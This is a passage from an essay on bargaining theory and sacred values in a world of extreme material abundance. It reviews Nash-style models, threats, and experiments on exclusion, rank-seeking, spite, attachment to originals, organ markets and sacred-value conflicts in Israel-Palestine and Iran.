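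Powell's argument is correct within its scope, and it makes the problem look more tractable, since people can create courts to enforce a deal over Jerusalem even though they can't duplicate the city. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would remove the obstacle Powell identifies. Without such contracts, people usually secure a promise with a deposit, which is forfeited if the promise is broken. Once goods were free, a deposit would work no better than a fine.

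The argument also assumes that both sides value a fair chance of winning. If a congregation believes that drawing lots for the shrine would itself be a betrayal, it will value the lottery less than its odds of winning would justify, and perhaps less than war, even if a contract makes the result perfectly binding.

### When one thing comes before everything else

The simplest way to model the refusal to trade a sacred value is as a strict priority. A person comparing two outcomes chooses the one that is better for the sacred value, and considers wealth only if the two are tied on that value.

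Such a person breaks one of Nash's assumptions, which he called continuity. Under this assumption, someone who prefers a Cadillac to a Buick, and a Buick to walking, must consider some gamble between the Cadillac and walking exactly as good as the Buick. They prefer the Buick when the chance of walking is high and the gamble when it is tiny. At some probability in between, the two are equally good, and that probability determines the Buick's utility.

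Suppose a family's first priority is to keep a parent's grave. The best outcome is to keep the grave and receive a fortune, the next is to keep the grave alone, and the worst is to lose it. The family would rather keep the grave alone than gamble between the best and worst outcomes, even if the chance of losing the grave is one in a billion. If that chance is zero, the family prefers the gamble, because it keeps the grave and receives the fortune. No probability therefore makes the family indifferent between the two options. Without one, utility numbers can't represent the family's preferences over gambles, and Nash's product of utilities can't be calculated. Compensation also fails, because no sum would leave the family just as happy without the grave.

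People with a strict priority and people in the satiable case both refuse any price, but they differ in the risks they will accept. The community in the second illustration, at 1,000 units of wealth, would accept a 0.3% risk of losing the shrine in return for unlimited riches, while the family would refuse any risk. Strict priority is the limit of the first illustration as the shrine's utility grows. If that utility rises from 3 to 5, the loser needs 99.3% of all wealth to be as well off as the winner, and at 10 the loser needs 99.995%.

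Hardly anyone puts one thing before everything else. A family that put a grave first in this way would spend every spare hour and penny guarding it, but most families visit twice a year. So the model probably exaggerates most real sacred values, and only experiments can show how people respond to actual offers. Within the model, A and B can still settle easily if A puts the shrine first and B merely likes it, because A will give B any amount of wealth to have it. The risk for A is that B may demand all of A's wealth.

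If both sides put the shrine before any amount of wealth, each prefers whichever outcome gives it the higher probability of getting the shrine, and considers wealth only when those probabilities are equal. The two sides' probabilities can add up to at most 1, so the conflict is zero-sum no matter what else they own.

Powell's lottery can still work under strict priority. If war would give A an even chance of the shrine, a coin toss gives A the same chance and spares everything else. But strict priority removes the margin for error that the costs of war provide. In Fearon's $100 example, those costs are high enough that a peaceful split exists even if each side believes it has a 69% chance of winning. If both sides ignore the costs, a lottery can satisfy them only if their estimates add up to no more than 100%. If one side puts its chance of winning at 51% and the other at 50%, no lottery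 can give both the chance they think they would have in a war.

Extreme abundance could have the same effect, though milder, on people who hold nothing sacred. War destroys buildings and machines, which would be almost free to replace. If the cost to each side in Fearon's example fell from $20 to $5, the range of acceptable splits would shrink from about $40 to about $10. Deaths would be as great a loss as ever, though, and they are presumably the main deterrent for most people.

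### Preferences without a limit

Linear preferences cause trouble in the opposite place. Their holders will trade a shrine for wealth, as the first column of the table shows, but they never have enough wealth. Suppose A wants as many monuments as possible to one god, B wants as many as possible to another, and each monument takes one unit of resources. If there are W units in all, then

uA + uB = W.

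If two sides each want all of a total W, an equal split leaves each W/2 short. With 2 units in all, each falls short by 1, and with 2,000 units, by 1,000. Both have far more monuments with the larger total, but each also has more to gain by taking the other's share, and this remains true however large the finite total becomes.

A linear preference and a satiable one are much easier to combine. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on how people might divide the universe, assigns the region around Earth to everyday human wants and the distant galaxies to people whose values have no upper limit.

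In the essay's example, having 99% of all resources is 99% as good as having everything for the second group, and the remaining 1% gives the first group 99% of what it wants. According to the essay, both bargaining rules should produce a division like this. This holds in a simple case where the first group's satisfaction rises in a straight line until it has 1% of everything and then stops rising. Nash's rule gives that group exactly 1%, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives it 0.99%.

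According to the essay, this works only where the two groups want different things. Some religious commitments concern particular places on Earth, such as Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges, and no amount of space elsewhere can satisfy them.

Two linear preferences can also be compatible if one use of resources serves both. In Forethought's example, a group that values only bliss and a group that values mainly wisdom might together create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. People whose values seem closer may have less to offer each other. Forethought also describes Annie and Bob, who both value worship but serve different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably make a better bargain with Claudia than with Bob, since no single act of worship serves both gods.

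Growth can also turn people with modest wants into people whose utility is linear in wealth. Suppose someone's utility is 10 ln x + y, where x is spending on comfort and y is spending on monuments. This person spends their first 10 units on comfort, because each adds more utility there than it would if spent on monuments, and spends the rest on monuments. They would build no monuments with a wealth of 10 units, but would spend 99.9% of a wealth of 10,000 on them. Forethought observes that the date of a bargain therefore matters. If such people bargained today, a share of ordinary comforts might give them most of what they want, but once they were rich, only more monuments would satisfy them.

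### Threats

Nash's first paper covered only situations in which neither party can affect the other's wellbeing without consent. Nosy preferences break this condition by definition, because A minds what B does at home whether or not they have agreed on anything. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations with threats. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail. These declarations fix the disagreement point, and the parties then share the gains from agreeing as in the first paper. Each party therefore chooses its threat for the effect on the bargain, and hopes never to carry it out.

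When the parties can pay each other in a currency that both value equally, the result is that A receives (s + d)/2 and B receives (s − d)/2, where s is the largest total the two can produce together. The quantity d is what A's payoff minus B's would be if A tried to make that difference as large as possible and B tried to make it as small as possible. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit this formula to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

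Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give an example of two hot-dog vendors who can sell to 200 customers at the beach or 80 at the airport. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If both go to the beach, they split the customers equally and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings are highest when the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport, earning $600 and $80. In the imagined contest both go to the beach, so d is 200, and the formula gives them $440 and $240. The first vendor therefore pays the second $160 a day to stay at the airport, because the second could otherwise go to the beach and halve the first one's sales.

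The same arithmetic applies when the damage is only to someone's feelings. Suppose A venerates a certain image, and B can print a copy and burn it. B has no wish to do so, and the trouble would lower B's payoff by 1 unit, but the burning would lower A's by 6. The highest total payoff is 0, when nothing is burned. If B carried out the threat, A's payoff minus B's would be −6 − (−1) = −5. A therefore ends up with −2.5 and B with +2.5, which means A pays B 2.5 not to burn the copy. If A did not care what happened to the copy, B would receive no payment. The more A cares, the larger the payment, so a loss of 20 would raise it to 9.5.

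The model assumes that B is bound to carry out the threat. Once A has refused to pay, B would only lose a unit by burning the image, so A may well doubt the threat and refuse. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that this problem is much smaller when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly. Economists argued in the 1960s and 1970s over whether Coase's theorem invites this kind of extortion. Medema (2014), in *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’ the Coase theorem, the extortion problem*, concludes that their answers depended on the assumptions in their models. The formula alone is a poor basis for predicting how often people would make such threats.

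People gain less from a threat when they would lose more by carrying it out. Kohlberg and Neyman consider an official whose approval a large number of people need before they can produce anything. The power to refuse gets the official 25% of everything they produce. If refusing without good reason brings an expected punishment equal to half of the lost output, the official's share falls to about 6%. Under extreme abundance, threats would become easier to carry out, since B could print and burn a million images as easily as one.

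Abundance also changes what people can gain from threats. Someone with satiable wants who already has every producible good gains nothing from being given more. That person might still threaten to burn the images unless A gives up a claim to the hill, using a nosy preference as leverage in a dispute over an exclusive claim. Someone with linear preferences would also gain from more resources. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, and people in Alice's position would have an obvious reason to object.

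## Experiments on rank, exclusion and originals

The payoffs in those bargains were imaginary. To find out whether people want rank for its own sake, or would accept a perfect copy of something they love, experimenters have to offer them the choice.

### Wanting what others cannot have

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, proposed that people enjoy a thing more when somebody else wants it even more and cannot get it. If the thing is worth vᵢ to its owner for its own sake, and vⱼ to the person who wants it most, its total value to the owner is

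vᵢ + α × max(vⱼ − vᵢ, 0),

where α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the strength of the motive. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ada and 16 to Ben, and α is 0.5. Ada gets 10 from the painting itself and another 3 from knowing that Ben wants it and lacks it. She would get nothing extra if Ben liked the painting less than she does, or if he already had one just as good.

This motive makes compensation harder. Without the motive, Ada would sell for anything above 10 and Ben would pay up to 16, leaving a gain of 6 to share. With it, Ada wants at least 13 and the gain falls to 3. As α approaches 1, the gain shrinks to zero, because Ada would lose as much in superiority as Ben would gain from the painting.

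Imas and Madarász tested the idea in four studies. In the first, 118 people recruited through a university, in groups of four, six or eight, wrote down the most they would pay for a T-shirt designed for the experiment. There was a shirt for everyone who offered enough. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to choose one, two or three people and barred them from buying. The others offered nearly 50% more on average than people in sessions where no one was barred, and their median offer was $5 rather than $2.50.

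Participants could not infer a shirt's quality from a die roll, but they might still have thought that shirts were running out. The second study, with 274 people, addressed this by auctioning one shirt in every session. When the experimenter randomly barred two of six people from bidding, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more on average than six people did in an ordinary auction, even though having fewer competitors should have lowered their bids.

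In other sessions, the experimenter asked everyone how much they wanted the shirt and barred those who wanted it least, so the winner could not take pleasure in owning something that an excluded person wanted more. Imas told Chicago Booth, his business school, that the effects of exclusion "completely went away" in this case, but the published results are mixed. Compared with the ordinary auction, average bids were 26 cents lower when two of six people were barred this way, but 88 cents higher when three of eight were. Barring three of eight people at random raised bids by $1.28, but the samples were too small to show whether this differed from the 88-cent increase.

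The third study gives much clearer evidence. Imas and Madarász recruited 446 people online and offered them a print of a painting by one of the two economists. Each person was in a group of four and named a price for each of three situations. In these, a computer would toss a coin for one, two or all three of the others and bar anyone whose coin came up heads. Some participants learned that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, and some that the others wanted it no more. Their average offers were as follows.

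| Others who might be barred | Others want it at least as much | Others want it no more |
|---|---|---|
| One | $3.67 | $3.33 |
| Two | $3.99 | $3.20 |
| Three | $4.35 | $3.24 |

Each person priced the same print every time, and a coin toss gives no information about its quality. Other people's enthusiasm might, but it would have raised all the offers in the middle column equally, and those offers rose further with each coin. In that column, 51% of people offered more when three others might be barred than when only one might. Another 20% offered less, so the taste for exclusion is common but far from universal.

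In the fourth study, 100 people said what they would pay for the print if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if a computer barred 40 of them at random. The median offer rose from $4 to $6. If each print cost $2 or more to supply, a seller would make more profit from the 60 people still allowed to buy than from all 100.

Imas and Madarász registered their plans for the last two studies in advance and released their data in *Superiority Seeking Replication Package* (2023), so anyone can check the calculations. Having another team repeat the experiments with different goods would be a stronger test, since all the evidence here comes from one T-shirt design and one painting.

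In their model, the effect disappears if the people a seller turns away can get a perfect substitute at the same price or less. Under extreme material abundance, anyone barred from buying the print could copy it, so the motive would stop adding value to goods that machines can produce. But the experimenters excluded people by rule, although they could have ordered more prints for a few dollars each. A club could exclude people by rule too, even in a world where everything was free. Its members might enjoy belonging more because others were excluded, and those others would want to be admitted, which no machine could arrange.

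### The platinum card

In work published in 2018, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied the same kind of desire among customers of an Indonesian bank. The bank offered some well-off customers a platinum credit card and others a plain-looking card with the same benefits. About 21% accepted the platinum card, and about 14% accepted the plain one. Customers were also more likely to use platinum cards in social settings, where others might see them.

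In a second experiment, existing platinum customers who learned that the bank had lowered the income needed for their card became more interested in a more expensive and more exclusive one. Bursztyn and his colleagues thought the card had become a weaker signal of wealth. Imas and Madarász think its holders may also have lost the pleasure of having something that poorer people wanted. Under either explanation, some holders wanted another card simply because more people could now have theirs, even though they could still use it to buy everything they could before. Abundance would similarly make almost every product with a waiting list available to more people.

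A last set of experiments had more hopeful results. Raising people's self-esteem seemed to reduce their demand for status goods, though Bursztyn and his colleagues called this evidence only suggestive. If it is right, some people buy platinum cards for reassurance, which they could get without outranking anyone.

### Paying to make others poorer

People who care about rank can raise their own position or pull others down. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) tested whether people would pay to pull others down. In the experiment, 116 people sat behind screens in groups of four and could win money by betting. Two people in each group also got larger stakes and a gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. By the end of the betting, these two had about £11 each on average, and the others had about £6.

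Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price of 2p to 25p per pound. Nobody could gain money by doing so, but 62.5% of the players destroyed some, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. Raising the price from 2p to 10p made no clear difference to how much they destroyed.

The limit on players' losses may have encouraged burning, but it probably doesn't explain the result. The experimenters topped up any negative balance to zero and paid everyone a £3 fee, so players who expected to lose everything could burn other people's money at no real cost. About 30% of those who burned money ended up below zero, but in the main sessions bankruptcy was no more common among burners than among players who burned nothing.

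Players destroyed more of the richest player's money than anyone else's, as they would if they cared about rank. However, those who had received no gift also seemed to care about how others had got their money, and were more willing to destroy a gift than winnings from a bet. Players who had received gifts behaved differently, and Zizzo and Oswald suspected that they expected an attack and were retaliating in advance.

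A more recent experiment separates concern about rank from concern about what people deserve. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) told 491 people in Britain about workers who had earned a £1 bonus by counting small pictures in a grid, some of them with an AI system's help. Each participant had 40p, and every penny they spent destroyed 5p of a worker's bonus. On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of a worker who had no access to AI, and more than half destroyed nothing. When the worker had used AI for all five tasks, they destroyed an average of 36%.

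All these workers had answered every question correctly and earned the same bonus, so rank cannot explain the difference between 10% and 36%. Participants apparently thought that people who had let a machine do the work deserved less. They also punished workers slightly more when the workers only said they hadn't used AI than when their screens proved it. Rank may explain some of the 10%, but so may spite or curiosity about what would happen. The participants were already due to receive more in total than the workers, £2.65 against £2, though the workers' bonus was larger than the 40p.

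People will also pay to make others richer. According to *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007), players in a laboratory game gave up money to reduce and to increase other people's incomes, even when there was no cooperation to reward or encourage. Income inequality strongly influenced their choices. Someone who wants to be ahead has no reason to pay for another person's gain, so a wish for equality fits this behaviour better.

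Resentment of unequal chances is harder to measure than resentment of unequal incomes. Sugden and Wang reported in 2020 that both sides destroyed resources after a card game in which one player could replace more cards than the other. Chlaß (2026) objects in *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions* that the winner also received nine lottery tickets and the loser three. The loser may therefore have been angry about the tickets rather than the rules.

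Much of the destruction in these experiments therefore seems to come from beliefs about fairness. If abundance reached everyone equally, people who act on those beliefs would have little to destroy. If it made the owners of machines far richer than everyone else, it might provoke them more than today's inequality does, since the workers lost part of their bonus for even modest help from a machine.

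### Coming last

Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013) isolated rank more cleanly in *Last-Place Aversion*. A computer randomly gave each player in a group a different sum, with $1 between neighbouring ranks. Each player then had to give an extra $2 to the person just above or just below them. Giving it to the person below meant falling one place while keeping the same amount of money.

Nearly everyone gave the money to the poorer person anyway, but the player in second-to-last place gave it to the richer one between a quarter and a half of the time. If this player has $2 and the person below has $1, giving that person $2 raises them to $3 and leaves the giver last. The players sat in separate cubicles and used screen names, so nobody risked losing a friend or a job over their choice.

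In another experiment, with 84 people, Kuziemko and colleagues offered each player a choice between a guaranteed sum and a gamble that was worth the same on average but could move the player up the ranking. Players in last place chose the gamble significantly more often than anyone else, and the other ranks did not clearly differ from one another. In some of the experiments, people also seemed to dislike being second from last, so the motive may be a more general aversion to being near the bottom.

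Kuziemko and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by surveying low-paid American workers when the federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour. More than 80% wanted a higher minimum, but support was significantly lower among those earning up to a dollar above the current minimum, who risked joining the lowest-paid group if it rose. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments because these workers may have other reasons to oppose an increase, such as fear of losing their jobs.

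The results suggest that many people will give up a place in the middle of a ranking to help someone poorer, but not if doing so would put them last. If incomes were equal, nobody would be last in income, but people could still come last in looks or at chess, and money would do little to change that.

### Small stakes

The experiments made no participant rich, and most of the sums were small. In one respect, this makes the laboratory more like a world of abundance, because nobody needed another T-shirt and the players who refused to fall into last place kept the same money either way. Poverty can't explain why they cared, so these experiments are good evidence that concern with rank and exclusion can persist after material needs are met.

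These experiments are much weaker evidence of how strong that concern would be. A person who pays an extra $2 for a T-shirt because others can't have one may not pay an extra $200,000 for a house for the same reason. Destroying a pound for 2p is also cheaper than almost any act of spite in ordinary life, and a participant with nothing else to do for half an hour may try it out of curiosity. The platinum card experiment is less open to this objection, because real customers were choosing a product they could go on using.

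Under extreme abundance, experimenters could also no longer use money to measure what people value. Money matters in these experiments because participants could spend it on other things, so paying an extra $2 means giving up a sandwich. If sandwiches and other goods were free, experimenters would learn nothing from an offer of $2, and burning a neighbour's money would do the neighbour no harm. Experimenters would have to ask what else people would give up for rank, such as an evening of their time or a vote on a public question.

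### Originals and perfect copies

In a 2008 study, the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom came closest to testing abundance itself. They used a conjuring trick to persuade a few dozen young children that a machine could copy any object exactly. The children could then keep their own object or take the copy. Some had brought a toy or blanket they were deeply attached to, and others a toy they merely liked.

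Children were much less willing to accept a copy of the object they were attached to than a copy of an ordinary favourite toy. Some would not let the experimenters put the object into the copying machine. The children wanted the original itself and could not have been worried about losing any of its features, because the machine was supposed to reproduce every stain and loose thread.

In a second experiment, Hood and Bloom told children that an object had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II and then appeared to copy it. The children often valued the Queen's object more than the copy, but did not when the object was valuable for another reason. An object's history can therefore matter even to a child who had no part in it. Rival claims are more likely over such an object than over a blanket that one child has slept with for four years, because any number of people may want something that belonged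 to a queen.

These were small samples of children in one country, and the strength of the preference seems to vary between cultures. In 2014, the psychologist Nathalia Gjersoe and colleagues found that Americans valued a sweater or an artwork connected with a particular person more than Indians did, but the two groups valued a genuine moon rock or dinosaur bone equally.

Bloom and George Newman later studied why adults prefer original art. In five experiments, published in 2012, they asked people to judge the value of originals and duplicates in imaginary cases. The answers suggested that people value an original painting both as the record of a unique creative act, which a copyist does not repeat, and for the artist's physical contact with it. A living painter could provide that contact on a large scale by handling a thousand copies, but this is impossible once the painter has died.

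Nobody in Newman and Bloom's experiments had to pay for an original, and people may claim to care more about an object's origin than their behaviour suggests. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people judged art more valuable when it was labelled as human-made. But in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story and told some of them that AI had written it. Those people thought less of the story than the others did, but they would pay just as much to finish it and spent just as long reading it. A story is a weak test of attachment to originals, though, because every printed copy has the same words and few readers want the manuscript.

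A human origin may matter more when only a few people can own the work. Imas reports an experiment with Mandel in which exclusivity added 44% to the value of art made by a person but only 21% to the value of art made by AI. Buyers may have assumed that AI could always make another. If so, the wish for an original and the wish to exclude others are partly the same desire, and a museum that showed the original to everyone would only partly satisfy it.

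Hood and Bloom's results suggest that perfect copying would end quarrels over most possessions, since children were much more willing to accept a copy of a toy they merely liked. It would not end the quarrel between two sisters who both want their mother's ring and would not accept a copy. But they could copy the ring, shuffle the two and take one each without learning which was the original. This would work like the coin toss for the shrine, except that neither sister would know who had won. It would fail if either sister would rather see the other wear the real ring than take a one-in-two chance of wearing a copy herself.

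## Experiments on whether payment overcomes moral objections

A sister who wants only her dead mother's original ring may still accept payment to give it up, but she may refuse any amount if she thinks selling it is wrong. As people grow richer, they can offer more to anyone who objects to what they do, at least until everyone has so much that a larger offer no longer persuades them. But larger offers help only if objectors are willing to accept payment, which economists and psychologists have tested in several ways.

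### Interfering for no gain

Many people who object to other people's choices have nothing of their own at stake, so it isn't obvious what a payment would compensate them for. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in Cologne that created this situation. Each of 303 people decided which of three payments a later participant could choose. One menu offered €15 in six months; €2 at once plus €9 in six months; or €4 at once plus €2 in six months. The 303 people could remove one or two options, or leave all three and send a warning. Their decisions did not affect their own pay. They also could not spare the later participant a struggle with temptation, because that participant ranked all three options without knowing which were available.

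In the main part of the experiment, 38.3% of the interveners never removed an option. Another 44.9% imposed a minimum level of patience at least once by removing the least patient option, which paid the most immediately, and sometimes the middle option too. Interveners removed the least patient option about a third of the time, although they could have advised against it instead.

Most participants who imposed a restriction meant well. When they could raise a different participant's pay by €1 at no cost to themselves, 86% did. They said their restriction left the other person better off in 65% of cases and worse off in 26%. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

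The interveners seem to have disapproved of impatience in general. They were no less strict when every payment was delayed by a week, which removes the lure of immediate cash. Those who were more patient with their own money imposed more patience on others, and they wrongly assumed that other people would choose much as they would. The interveners took some account of the other person's wishes, and were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and regretted it than with people who were happy to be impatient.

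Interveners chose between the full menu and the restricted one when the other person would get slightly more or less money with one of them. Nobody offered the interveners themselves money to stop. On average, those who had removed options treated the restriction as worth about 5 cents to the other person, but the estimate was too noisy to show that they saw any benefit in it. If it is roughly right, giving the other person a few cents more with the full menu would have made up for the lost restriction.

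Under extreme material abundance, nobody would need protection from taking €4 too soon. People might still want to protect others from a dangerous drug or a reckless operation, and a few cents would not make up for the harm either could cause.

In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) compared people's willingness to restrict a stranger's choice with their willingness to inform it, in two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. The stranger could take a sure $4 or gamble on an even chance of $10 or nothing, and was about to gamble because they had the odds wrong. At the true odds, they would have preferred the $4. About a third of participants intervened when the only way to do so was to take the choice away and give the stranger $4, while more than 80% told the stranger the true odds when they had that option. It made little difference whether the stranger had miscalculated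 or received false information.

Bartling and his colleagues estimated from the second experiment that 34.4% of participants would inform the stranger but not restrict the choice, out of respect for the stranger's freedom. Another 52.9% cared only about the stranger's welfare. This group included people, 17.5% of all participants, who judged that welfare by some standard other than the stranger's own preferences. Better information would end most of the interference in this experiment, but it would not satisfy people who thought the stranger wanted the wrong thing.

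The Cologne figures look higher partly because they count anyone who removed an option in any of several rounds. In both experiments, though, a large minority refused to restrict others even when they thought they knew better, so they would not need to be paid to leave the Sunday weavers alone.

### Paying kidney donors

Worry about other people's mistakes also affects what the law allows them to sell. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), a study of how people govern others who may know less, suggests that fear of the seller's later regret is an important reason people oppose organ markets. American parents' worries about tattoos are a milder example of the same fear. Economists call a sale a repugnant transaction when both parties want it and other people think it should not be allowed.

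Almost every country except Iran forbids payment for a kidney. About 95,000 Americans were waiting for one when Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked 2,666 American residents whether they would legalize payment. Each respondent considered one system, in which either a public agency or the patient paid the donor $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in a form such as tuition vouchers. Respondents said whether they would prefer this system to the existing ban at each of five levels of transplant supply, from no increase to enough for everyone who needed a kidney.

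About 46% supported payment at every level, even with no extra transplants. About 21% opposed it at every level, including the one at which every patient got a kidney. Another 18% opposed it at first but came to support it once the gain was large enough, so nearly half of these last two groups combined changed their minds. A further 4.5% supported payment at first but turned against it as the number of transplants rose. The rest followed no single pattern.

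Elias and his colleagues described these responses with a simple formula. A person supports the new system if

Π + ρQ > 0,

where Q is the number of extra transplants, ρ is the value the person puts on each one, and Π is how much the person likes or dislikes the system apart from its results. Suppose someone's dislike is −12 and every thousand extra transplants is worth 1. That person changes sides at 12,000. With a dislike of −25, the same person would oppose payment throughout the survey, because meeting the whole need took only about 19,000 extra transplants a year. The 21% may therefore include people whose price, in lives, was higher than the survey could offer, as well as people who had none.

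Support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did, but the size of the payment made no clear difference. By the survey's estimates, the share of patients receiving a kidney would have had to rise by 57 percentage points to make up for this drop in support, which is more than the whole gap between the present supply and the need. Respondents mainly thought it unfair that some patients could pay and others could not.

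Abundance would remove that objection, since every patient could pay. It might also remove the question, because nobody would need to buy a kidney if machines could grow one. People who opposed payment at every level could then keep their opinion without depriving any patient of a transplant. A machine-made substitute would work less well for prostitution, another trade many people find repugnant, if customers want a human being.

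Elias and his colleagues also tested whether people would give up money to stand by their objections. They offered most respondents an extra dollar for allowing the researchers to donate another dollar to a foundation that supports wider compensation for donors. Of those who had opposed payment at every level, 21.4% accepted, compared with 42.9% of the others. The gap suggests that many of the objectors were sincere. But most of the other respondents also turned down the dollar, so refusing did not always reflect a moral objection. A one-dollar offer also can't show how the objectors would have responded to a much larger one.

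### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

In the kidney survey, the benefit offered for accepting payment was more lives saved. Objectors might have reacted worse if they had been offered money themselves. The psychologist Philip Tetlock explained why by classifying trade-offs by what lies on each side. A *routine trade-off* sets one ordinary good against another, such as a cheaper flat against a shorter journey to work. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, such as a child's life against money. A *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

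In an experiment that Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for an operation that would save a boy's life. When the money could instead go to the hospital's other needs, readers thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. They thought better of him for taking his time when the choice was between the boy and another child. They apparently felt that a decent person should agonize over choosing between two lives, but should not even consider weighing a life against money.

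Offering payment might backfire. In the strict-priority model of a sacred value, a family that would not sell a grave for any sum would still rather lose it with compensation than without. But if the family sees the offer as an insult, it may be angrier to lose the grave with compensation, a reaction the model cannot account for.

The classification also suggests how to reduce the anger. A health minister who closes a ward to save money can tell the public that the savings will pay for treating sicker patients elsewhere. This presents a taboo trade-off as a tragic one, and it may be an honest explanation or an excuse.

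### Money and apologies in the Middle East

Most of the early experiments asked American students about imaginary cases. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked people about a real dispute they were living through. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

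All of them opposed the compromises, some absolutely. Among the settlers, 46% said that Jews must never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit to their people. About 80% of the refugees said the same of their right to return to their former homes in Israel, and 54% of the students said it of both that right and Jerusalem. Ginges and his colleagues called these people moral absolutists.

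Each person then judged a hypothetical peace deal that would create two states. A randomly chosen third saw only the deal, another third saw it with an added benefit for their own side, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. The first set of deals involved land, the right of return and Jerusalem.

| Who judged the deal | What their side would give up | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
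|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli settlers | 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Palestinian refugees | Their right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States and the European Union | Israel renounces the West Bank, which it regards as its own by sacred right |
| Palestinian students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year for ten years from Israel to each family | Israel formally declares the same renunciation |

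Adding a benefit to the deal made opponents who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as ordinary bargaining theory predicts. Absolutists instead became angrier and more supportive of violence. This happened among both Israelis and Palestinians.

Other versions of the deal offered settlers and refugees a life of peace and prosperity, free of the threat of attack, instead of money. This offer comes closer to abundance than any other in these experiments, but absolutists reacted to it as they had to the money, by becoming more hostile.

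The symbolic concessions reduced absolutists' hostility, although the researchers designed them to have no material value. For example, the settlers' deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so a Palestinian promise to give up the right of return would not change how many it admitted. With that promise, the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support violence were a quarter of what they were without it. A symbolic Israeli concession roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger or disgust. It also halved the odds that absolutist refugees would report joy at the news of a suicide attack. Halving even odds lowers the probability from 50% to about 33%.

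The concessions probably did not work by making peace look more likely, since they did not make people more confident that the deal would be carried out. In a 2006 interview, Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, asked for an Israeli apology for 1948, after which "we can talk" about the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said his side could deal once it felt that Hamas had recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

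An apology costs no money, but some people on the side that makes it will see it as a betrayal. One concession that calmed absolutist refugees was Israel's recognition that their right of return was historically legitimate. When settlers judged a deal that required Israel to give this recognition, the absolutists among them saw it as sacrificing something sacred. Their hostility fell when the deal also required the Palestinians to recognize the Jewish people's right to the land. Trading one sacred claim for another can therefore help both sides, whereas a one-sided apology may only shift anger from the side that receives it to the side that makes it.

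The experiments have several weaknesses. The deals were hypothetical, so nobody turned down real money. A billion dollars a year came to only roughly $140 for each Israeli at the time, and the amount may have insulted some settlers. Ginges and his colleagues tested most of their predictions with one-tailed tests, which make it easier for an expected result to reach statistical significance. The experiments also found that concessions made extreme reactions less common, but did not show that absolutists would accept the deals.

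The anthropologist Scott Atran, one of the researchers, reports in a 2018 Library of Social Science essay that offers of money or peace also backfired among Indonesians, Indians and Afghans. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one conflict, but Atran worked with the same psychologists in these studies, so they are not independent replications.

### Iran's nuclear programme

In *Emerging sacred values* (2009), Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues studied a newer cause than holy land, Iran's nuclear programme. They asked 75 Iranians about a deal in which Iran would give up the programme and the United States would greatly reduce its military aid to Israel. Participants who said that Iran should not stop the programme, however great the benefits, predicted more anger and less support for the deal if the European Union also paid Iran $40 billion. But only eight people held that view,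 so about four of them judged each version of the deal.

A larger, later study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010), surveyed 1,418 Iranians about nuclear energy, and 193 of them (14%) refused to give it up at any price. In the basic deal, both Iran and Israel would give up their nuclear energy programmes. Some people considered a version that added $40 billion for Iran, and others considered one in which the United Nations would impose more sanctions if Iran refused.

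The researchers found no significant difference between the reward and the threat, so they combined the two. Among the 14%, adding either one lowered approval and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The results did not change when the researchers accounted for how misleading each person found the deal, in case suspicion of a trick had caused this reaction. Because the main tests combined reward and threat, they cannot show how much of the effect was due to the money.

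The money didn't persuade the other 86% either. They expected about as much anger, and approved of the deal about as much, with the reward or threat as without it. They may have thought $40 billion was too little for a country of Iran's size, or they may not have taken an imaginary offer seriously.

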